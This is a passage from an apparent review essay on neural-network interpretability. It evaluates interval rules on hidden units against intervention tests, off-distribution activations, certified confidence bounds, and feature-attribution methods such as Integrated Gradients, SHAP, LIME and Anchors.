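The effect is clearly larger for the target pattern, which is good evidence that the neurons do some of what their rules suggest. But the abstract's claim of a roughly five- to tenfold difference holds only for the last two rows, and only on 48 squares. Singh and colleagues added the 48-square version after finding weak results for the 12 squares nearest the centre. On all 60 squares, the difference is about two- to fourfold.

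The measured effect also depends heavily on which quantity is used. Zeroing the neurons lost only 0.6% of predictions across the 60 squares when a prediction counted as lost only if an illegal move entered the model's top choices. The model spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves and gives illegal ones almost none, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one. For a network like this, results of the move-out test should include the change in probability as well as the lost predictions.

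The control in this experiment changes the position but keeps the same neurons, so it shows that the neurons matter more for one pattern than for another, but not that they matter more than other, equally active neurons. Singh and colleagues also replaced well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. Accuracy stayed high, but fell sharply when they set the same neurons to their average values. The trees therefore seem to capture most of what the later layers use from these neurons.

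They infer that the model has other ways of predicting the same moves, because zeroing had only a partial effect. They also looked for a second copy of the board. At the end of layer 5, a linear probe could read the state of each square with 99.4% accuracy. After they removed the directions it used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three possible states. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but it doesn't test for duplicates among the neurons that use the board.

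Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, intervened first and learned rules afterward. They replaced channels in the output of a language model's feed-forward blocks with their average values and recorded which answers changed. To avoid testing each channel separately, they replaced large groups and kept splitting the groups that had an effect. For each influential channel, they then learned a rule about the prompt, such as a range for one of its numbers, that predicts when replacing the channel changes the answer.

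On arithmetic with whole numbers below 300, this gave:

| Model | Accuracy | Influential channels | Rules that held up on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

A rule passed if its Matthews correlation with the changes was at least 0.70. In all three models, every correct answer had at least one influential channel whose replacement alone made it wrong, though GPT-J gave few correct answers. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, 23 channels in Qwen2-7B had rules that passed, and every correct answer again had at least one channel whose replacement could make it wrong.

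The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In Qwen2-7B, replacing one channel in layer 4 cut accuracy on a sample of correctly answered prompts from 100% to 3% where the starting rule applied, and to zero where it did not. The model may need this channel to function in general, so replacing it reveals little about how the model adds numbers. A control with equally active units would help test for this, but Sovrano and colleagues did not report one.

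The cut-off for an influential channel is also lenient, because the upper confidence bound on the share of changed answers has to reach 20% in only one of two groups of prompts. One channel qualified even though replacing it changed only 11% of answers. But the search can miss channels that duplicate each other, because it keeps a channel only if replacing that channel alone has an effect. Sovrano and colleagues claim only evidence of necessity, which corresponds to the move-out test.

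None of these studies tested a learned interval rule by intervention. McMillan scored his rules by precision, recall and number of conditions, and did not intervene on the units. Fischer and colleagues came closer by zeroing the weights from the units in their on/off rules, which resembles a move-out test. Haider and colleagues intervened on neurons only within a class's range of activations, but those ranges are not interval rules. No published study appears to have run all three tests on interval rules learned from recorded activations, although one could easily have been overlooked.

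The tests would take little compute for McMillan's digit network, since each intervention would require rerunning only the last two layers. The rules may well do badly on them, because three pooling units can rarely outweigh the thousands of others that feed the next layer. If the interventions changed few predictions, the rules would be good predictors of the output but not a good explanation of what produces it.

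### Activations that never occur in normal running

The main objection to all these tests is that an intervention can put the network into a state that no input produces. The network's response to such a state may be irrelevant to how it normally works.

This is difficult to avoid, even when every value comes from a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a simple proof for activation vectors that fill a round region of radius $r$. If we take the first coordinate from $u$ and the second from $v$, the new point lies outside the region whenever

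$$u_1^2+v_2^2>r^2.$$

Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) both lie inside it, but swapping a value between them can produce (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside. Enough swaps are certain to produce such points. If natural activations filled a box, swaps would never leave it, but units in real networks are correlated, so their activations probably don't fill one.

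An unnatural state does not distort a test if its unnatural features don't affect the later layers. In the original three-unit network, the tests create combinations that no input can produce, such as $a=0.2$ with $c=0.2$, but the results are still right because only $a$ affects the score. In the network with the backup unit $e$, an unnatural state makes the result misleading. Moving $b$ into its interval on a "no" input switches $e$ on and makes the score $b-0.5$, so the move-in test shows a gain of 100% for the rule about $b$. Yet $e$ is zero on all the data, where $b$ never contributes to an answer.

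Liu and Chen built this situation into real language models. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds just above any value their test prompts produced, so the pathways stayed inactive in normal running but an intervention could activate them. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which interventions had changed the answer only through a hidden pathway. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between singular and plural verbs and choosing between "he" and "she".

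Rejecting interventions that move activations far from their natural values did not work as a safeguard against false successes. Two standard distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying false successes on the pronoun task, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, and never got above 0.62 on either task. If anything, the interventions that worked through a planted pathway stayed closer to natural activations.

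Liu and Chen's method checks the later layers instead. After an intervention, it forces each later unit back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much support for the answer disappears. In the network with $e$, this means keeping $e$ at zero. The rule about $b$ then gains nothing, which shows that its apparent success was false. Moving $a$ out of its interval loses 83% of predictions, as in the original network, which reveals the effect that the backup had hidden.

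The method identified false successes well (AUROC 0.82 to 1) when the pathway pushed individual units out of their normal ranges. It did much worse on the three larger models (0.39 to 0.70) when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. This matters for interval rules because choosing a value within a unit's natural range, or even within the rule's interval, does not make the whole activation vector natural.

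In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of one method's successes on the verb task did. That method searches for a direction that changes the answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information, which steers it towards unusual routes. The three tests for interval rules involve no optimisation, so they should be less prone to this problem. But Liu and Chen's check can miss abnormal combinations, so the low figures do not prove that such effects are rare.

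One reply to the objection is to use replacement values from real inputs, as the three tests do. But a seemingly minor difference in the replacement value can change the conclusion. When Sovrano and colleagues replaced each channel in Qwen2-7B with an observed value close to its average, instead of the average itself, the number of influential channels with rules fell by nearly two-thirds, from 135 to 50.

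Real values also help more if they all come from the same donor, because the named units then have a combination of values that occurs in practice. A donor whose other units have values similar to the original input's is better still. Copying the whole layer from one donor would guarantee a natural state, but it would only reproduce the donor's output and reveal nothing about particular units.

No choice of donor can fully answer the objection. In the small network's data, $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so any state that could separate their effects is unnatural. We therefore have to decide whether the claim covers only the data or also inputs on which $a$ and $b$ would differ. The move-out and move-in tests are informative only about the broader claim.

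Another reply is to train the model on the interventions, so that they are no longer unusual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It is trained to fill in masked words in text, so masking a word to test whether it influenced the output gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. The model also passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, which users can strengthen or suppress.

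This makes removing an input word a normal event for the model, but it does not do the same for arbitrary changes to hidden units. A comparable network for interval rules would have to train with some of its activations replaced by values from other inputs. Training this way might make the tests more trustworthy, but it would probably also lead the network to keep duplicates, and it cannot help with a network someone else has already trained.

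### What a certified result guarantees

The results of the three tests are averages over a sample, so they need error bars. The usual confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of trials in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes a lucky result more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a statistical method that allows for this kind of stopping.

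The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and defines a score between 0 and 1, such as whether a prediction was lost. The target $\theta$ is the average score over all of them, and $\hat\theta_n$ is the average over the first $n$ trials. With a fixed number of trials, the true value lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ with $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These smaller error probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all possible values of $n$, so the intervals hold at every step simultaneously, whenever the researcher decides to stop.

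This widens the interval. After 1,000 trials with $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 9.5 percentage points instead of 4.3. A second version, which adapts to how much the scores vary, removes much of the added width. On GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested how well restoring a few attention heads brought back the model's original behaviour. After 2,000 trials, the margin was about 7 points with the simple version and about 0.5 with the adaptive one.

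A certified number applies only to the kind of interventions used to obtain it. In one experiment, Asiaee reduced a 512-unit layer of a digit network to the 256 units that varied most, then swapped activations between images in both versions. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A report on an interval rule should therefore state how the researcher chose the inputs, the donor inputs and the replacement values.

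As Asiaee points out, the guarantee does not cover whether the score measures the right thing. In the network with the duplicate $d$, enough trials would correctly certify that moving $a$ out of its interval changes almost no predictions, but someone could still wrongly conclude from this that the network does not use $a$.

The same method can certify the difference between a rule's units and their matched controls. Running both on the same inputs and donors is best, because differences between inputs then partly cancel. Asiaee used this kind of paired comparison on two ways of shrinking the digit network and found a difference of 3.3 points. The margin was 6.7 points with the simple method and 1.6 with the adaptive one, so the difference was distinguishable from zero only with the adaptive method.

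## Comparing interval rules with feature attribution

Feature attribution scores features or units by their influence on the output. Many attribution methods have an advantage over McMillan's search because they use the network itself, not only recorded activations. But it is harder to say what would make an attribution wrong.

### How attribution arrives at its numbers

Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, explains the difference between the output on an input $x$ and the output on a baseline $b$, such as an all-black image. It moves from $b$ to $x$ in a straight line and measures at each point how fast the output changes with each feature. A feature's score is the average of these rates, multiplied by the feature's total change:

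$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2x_2$, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The path is $(2t,3t)$, where the two rates are $2x_1x_2=12t^2$ and $x_1^2=4t^2$. The scores are therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=2\int_0^1 12t^2\,dt=8,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=3\int_0^1 4t^2\,dt=4.$$

The two attributions add up to 12, which is exactly $f(2,3)-f(0,0)$. The method always divides up the whole difference, but the shares depend on the baseline. With (2, 0) as the baseline, $x_1$ doesn't change along the path, so it gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 12. With (0, 3), $x_1$ gets 12 and $x_2$ gets 0. The ranking of the two features reverses between these baselines, even though the input and the function stay the same.

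A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, measures the effect of switching that feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. That effect depends on which features have already switched, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. In the example with the baseline (0, 0), $f$ is zero when either feature is zero, so the first switch has no effect and the second adds 12. Each feature goes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 6, compared with 8 and 4 from Integrated Gradients. SHAP is a popular family of tools for computing or estimating Shapley values.

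Splitting a joint effect like this can mislead. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from consumer credit. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The short history and heavy credit use get a Shapley value of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would.

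Feature attribution also requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes two common approaches. One replaces the absent features with reference values, and the other averages the output over all inputs that share the values of the present features. The two agree only if the features are independent.

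The choice matters a great deal in the three-unit network, where the score is $a-0.5$ and the data always have $x_1=x_2$. On the input (0.8, 0.8), the score is 0.3, and its average over the data is 0. Here are the Shapley values of the three units under each definition:

| What "absent" means | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the unit with values from other inputs | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| average over inputs that match the other units | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

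The first definition singles out $a$, which McMillan's search cannot do, because it runs the later part of the network on changed activations. But this creates combinations of activations that never occur in the data, so it faces the same objection as any intervention. The second definition uses only activations that occur in the data. For this input, any one of the three units determines the other two in the data, so the second definition cannot separate $a$ from $b$ or $c$.

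### What would refute each explanation

The rule "if $a$ is at least 0.6, the answer is yes" predicts the answer for every input where $a$ is at least 0.6, so a single "no" among those inputs refutes it. If the rule is stated with a precision of 98%, refuting it takes more than one exception, but it is still clear which inputs count as evidence.

The score of 8 for $x_1$ is what the formula gives for this input and baseline. It is not a prediction, in this sense, that setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the output by 8, so the score isn't wrong even though the output falls by 12.

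Shanklin and colleagues point out that an attribution can be read as a prediction of how the output changes when a feature is perturbed, as a ranking of features by importance, or as a way to pick out an important set of features, those with the highest scores. We can test any of these readings, but we have to choose one first because the method that produced the scores doesn't determine which is meant. An interval rule is less ambiguous because it has the form of a sufficient condition.

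Some attribution methods come closer than others to making predictions. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on inputs near $x$ and uses the linear model's weights as scores. The linear model predicts an output for each input near $x$, but it doesn't specify how far from $x$ we should trust those predictions. An interval rule's bounds specify where the rule applies.

None of this makes a rule more faithful, since the rule about $b$ is just as easy to test as the rule about $a$. An attribution method can also score the units on any input, whereas a rule applies only to inputs inside its box and doesn't rank its conditions.

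### McMillan's ten sevens

McMillan compared his rules about pixels with four methods on the first ten images that his digit network classified as a 7. Three of the methods use gradients: Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and Guided Grad-CAM. DeepLift passes differences from a baseline back through the layers. According to Sarpong and Commey, one version of it converges to Integrated Gradients when the differences are small, so these two methods are not really independent. Guided Grad-CAM combines a coarse map of important regions with a finer map of pixels.

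The fourth, the Contrastive Explanation Method, is more like a rule. It looks for a subset of the bright pixels that the network still classifies as a 7, and for dark pixels that would change the classification if they were bright.

McMillan judged the results by eye:

- Integrated Gradients and DeepLift gave almost every pixel of the digit a positive or negative score, so they did not point to any particular part of it.
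- Guided Grad-CAM narrowed things down somewhat on some images.
- The Contrastive Explanation Method picked out a small part of the digit on five of the ten images, but McMillan thought that one could draw a 2 or a 4 that fitted those five explanations. Its other explanations seemed precise to him but not simple.
- His own rules pointed to the sharp corner at the upper right of the 7 and to the dark area around it.

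He concludes that none of the gradient methods offers a clear explanation. This conclusion is based on his own judgement of ten images of one digit, without a common measure, and he invented one of the methods being compared. The comparison does support the modest claim that the rules are shorter and easier to read as a description of what a 7 looks like.

The comparison doesn't support the claim that the rules are more faithful. If the network uses nearly every pixel of the digit, a map that marks nearly every pixel is more accurate, and a rule that picks out one corner is a simplification. Negative scores inside the digit aren't necessarily a fault either, since a stroke in a 7 can also count towards a 2. McMillan's pixel rules use about 12 pixels on average, but a heat map could also show only its 12 highest scores, so the difference in length is partly a matter of presentation.

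He criticizes the gradient methods for ignoring the background, but as he notes, this happens because he used an all-black baseline. In the formula for Integrated Gradients, a pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline has $x_i-b_i=0$, so its score is zero however the network uses it. With a grey baseline, the background pixels could have received nonzero scores.

McMillan considers the most important advantage of his rules to be that they predict the output, with an average precision of 99.6% on the test images (counting only rules that matched at least one). A heat map has no precision to measure because it doesn't determine which other images match it. We could turn one into a rule by putting bounds on its highest-scoring pixels, but the precision would then depend on our choice of bounds as well as on the map. So the 99.6% shows that the rules can do something heat maps aren't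 designed to do, but it isn't evidence that they are better at finding what the network uses.

### How faithful is attribution?

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed an early sanity check for feature attribution that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The heat map should degrade as the weights are replaced, and if it doesn't, it cannot be describing what the network learned. This check resembles the control for interval rules that uses an untrained copy of the network. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such checks among the common problems of attribution.

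Sarpong and Commey also describe two results about disagreement between attribution methods. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Sarpong and Commey take this to mean that some disagreement is unavoidable. Both results are good reasons to report the baseline and other settings along with the scores. They don't show that every attribution is unfaithful, because two methods can disagree when they measure different things, as the attributions with baselines (2, 0) and (0, 3) did above.

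Researchers have usually judged attributions by deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how far the probability of the predicted class drops. An insertion test keeps the highest-scoring pixels while replacing the others, and a good attribution should keep the probability high. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, asked what happens if someone optimises an attribution directly for the insertion test. They also measured how much the changes to the image disturbed the network's activations in its last feature-extraction layer. These are some of their results for an image classifier called VGG16:

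| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Change in activations | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| optimised, no constraint | 0.729 | 0.185 | 3.62 | 0.34 |
| optimised, activations held close | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The unconstrained version had the highest insertion score by a wide margin, but it also disturbed the activations most, more than six times as much as the constrained version. It marked pixels as important in over 92% of all-black images, which contain nothing to identify. An attribution can therefore score high on the insertion test and still be useless as an explanation.

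Integrated Gradients shows the opposite pattern. It had the best deletion score in three of the four combinations of network and dataset, but the worst insertion score in all four and the least similar activations. Removing the pixels it ranks highest ruins the prediction, but keeping them doesn't preserve it. One possible reason is that its top pixels are scattered across the image, so replacing them acts like noise, which would damage the prediction even if the network didn't rely on those particular pixels.

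Removing pixels that the network uses should change its activations, so a large change isn't a fault in itself. Zhang and McMillan call preserving activations a proxy, and they designed their constrained version to do well on it. The black images are more convincing evidence than the activation measurements. A search that optimises the precision of interval rules can fail in the same way.

#### Attribution on internal features

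The studies above scored pixels, but *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scored units inside a language model, which makes it more relevant to interval rules. Xie and Al-Moubayed used 32,768 features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained a probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative from these features and computed each feature's SHAP score for the probe's output. Then they changed the features one at a time and measured how each change affected the language model's likelihood of producing "wonderful" rather than "awful".

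Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the size of the measured effects, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network probe. The sign of the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. On the neural network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much better with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the features that matter.

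Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared scores computed for each sentence with scores averaged over many sentences. The table gives the mean correlation with the measured effects, first for all the features they considered and then for only those that were active in the sentence:

| | Linear probe: per sentence | Linear probe: averaged | Neural probe: per sentence | Neural probe: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
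| Importance, all features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Importance, active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, all features | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction, active only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The scores for individual sentences rank importance far better than the averaged scores only when the comparison includes inactive features. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, and the averaged scores cannot reflect which features are inactive in a given sentence. Among active features alone, the scores for individual sentences have no advantage, and for the neural probe the averaged scores rank importance better.

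The advantage in direction remains, but mostly because the averaged scores point the wrong way, since even the scores for individual sentences barely track the true direction (0.14 and 0.09).

A second experiment used edited sentences, so the source of the change was known. SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activations had changed when the researchers added a clause expressing an opinion (AUROC 0.79), but little better than guessing when they deleted the one word that carried the opinion (0.52).

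The study tested only one small model on one task. Another weakness is that the SHAP scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure effects on the language model's own output. A probe can rely on features that the model ignores, so some of the mismatch may come from the probe rather than from SHAP. Even so, controlling for activity affected the results, which is a good reason to compare an interval rule's units with equally active ones.

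#### When the criteria disagree

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle which attribution is most faithful, because the standard criteria can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a made-up model that has four features and a score of 20 on the input. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions by how well the scores predict these drops (infidelity), by how much of the score is lost when only the top two features remain (sufficiency), and by how much is lost when the top two are removed (comprehensiveness):

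| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best by one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features lowers the score from 20 to 1. This happens because the features work in combination, which removing them one at a time cannot reveal.

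The example proves that such reversals are possible but does not show how often they happen in real networks. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criterion should depend on what the explanation is used for, which favors sufficiency for an interval rule.

### Do rules or scores help people predict a model?

Another way to compare interval rules with feature attribution is to test whether people who see an explanation can predict what the model will do next. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed three measures: how often people think they can predict the model, how often they are right when they think so, and how much effort predicting takes. The first two resemble the recall and precision of a rule.

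The same researchers then developed Anchors, the best-known method for explaining single predictions with rules. An anchor is a short list of conditions on the input, such as the presence of certain words. When the conditions hold, the model will very probably give the same answer, even if the rest of the input changes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) reports a user study in which people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs with higher precision and less effort when given anchors than when given linear explanations or no explanation.

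Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test with 32 students. Participants first predicted the model's outputs without any explanations, then studied explanations of other inputs and tried again. They had to answer every question, and the models were wrong on as many of the test items as they were right, so guessing the correct label didn't help. One task was to predict a model's answer about a person's income from a table of data, and the other was to predict its verdict on a film review. This is how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

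| | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Text | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Predicting new inputs | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Predicting edited inputs | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

The last two rows divide the same experiment by type of question instead of type of data. Only LIME's gain on tabular data is statistically significant. The confidence intervals are wide enough for the two methods to be equally good, so the results don't show that scores are better than rules.

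The requirement to answer every question probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier study. Hase and Bansal introduced it because a measure that lets people skip questions favours very specific explanations. A rule with high precision and low recall helps only on the few inputs it matches, so it scores well only if people may skip the rest. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, but McMillan's rules, with an average recall of 12% for units and 0.5% for pixels, would do very badly if people had to answer every question.

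They also asked participants to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped people with edited inputs. This is another reason not to rely on McMillan's visual comparison, which is based on readers' impressions of the explanations.

Later results are no more encouraging. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change the inputs and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help, even when the model was linear. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the human participants with a trained algorithm. The algorithm did better with LIME (94% to 100%) than with Anchors (89% to 95%), the same order as in Hase and Bansal's results on tabular data. However, it saw each test input together with its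 explanation, and Hase and Bansal warn that explanations such as LIME's can reveal the answer.

All of these studies used rules or scores on inputs. Rules on hidden units would be harder to use, because a person would need either the recorded activations or good labels for the units. Even if people used such rules successfully, that would establish only the rules' fidelity.

### A fair test

A fair comparison has to put both methods into the same form. The simplest way is to let attribution choose the units and then fit intervals to them:

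1. Choose a layer, a set of predictions to explain, and a number of units $k$. Set aside test inputs that neither method will use.
2. Learn an interval rule with $k$ units for each prediction.
3. Compute an attribution for the units of the same layer, with the score of the predicted class as the output, and take the $k$ units with the largest scores, positive or negative.
4. Fit intervals to those units with the same search, data and settings. Adjust the settings until both rules have about the same recall, since a narrower box tends to have higher precision.
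5. Do the same for $k$ random units that are about as active as the chosen ones.
6. Measure the precision and recall of all three rules on the test inputs.
7. Run the same interventions on all three (moving the units out of their intervals, moving them in, and holding them while the others vary), with the same donors.

The baseline in the third step matters because many conditions in an interval rule require a unit to be low. If the baseline is zero, a ReLU unit that is off gets an attribution score of zero and can never be selected, like the background pixels in McMillan's images. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the mean activation as their baseline for a similar reason, because about 87% of their features are zero on a typical input. It would be sensible to report results for more than one baseline.

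Fitting intervals on random units shows how much of a rule's precision comes from fitting the intervals and how much from choosing the units. In a layer with thousands of correlated units, intervals fitted on almost any active units may predict quite well.

Neither method would necessarily do better on both the sixth and seventh steps. The search has an advantage on the sixth because it picks units for their precision, and attribution has an advantage on the seventh because it uses the later layers. In the earlier example of a score that adds up ten activations, the search picked an eleventh unit that equalled the sum but had no effect on the score, so its rule would fail every intervention. With $k=1$, Integrated Gradients would give the eleventh unit exactly zero and pick one of the ten. If the ten vary equally and independently, the chosen unit accounts for only a tenth of the variation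 in the score, so its rule will be much less precise, but changing the unit does change the score. Combining the two results into one number would hide this difference.

This also suggests a hybrid method that searches only units with substantial attribution scores. In the three-unit network, this would remove $b$ and $c$ before the search began, provided the attribution replaces absent units instead of averaging over matching inputs. The method might fail in larger networks, because SHAP scores only weakly tracked the effects of features in GPT-2. The test above could show whether it does.

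McMillan's comparison is not such a test because it has no common measure and no interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on the features that attribution had scored, but did not fit intervals to them or compare them with a learned rule. Another study may have combined interventions with a comparison of this kind.
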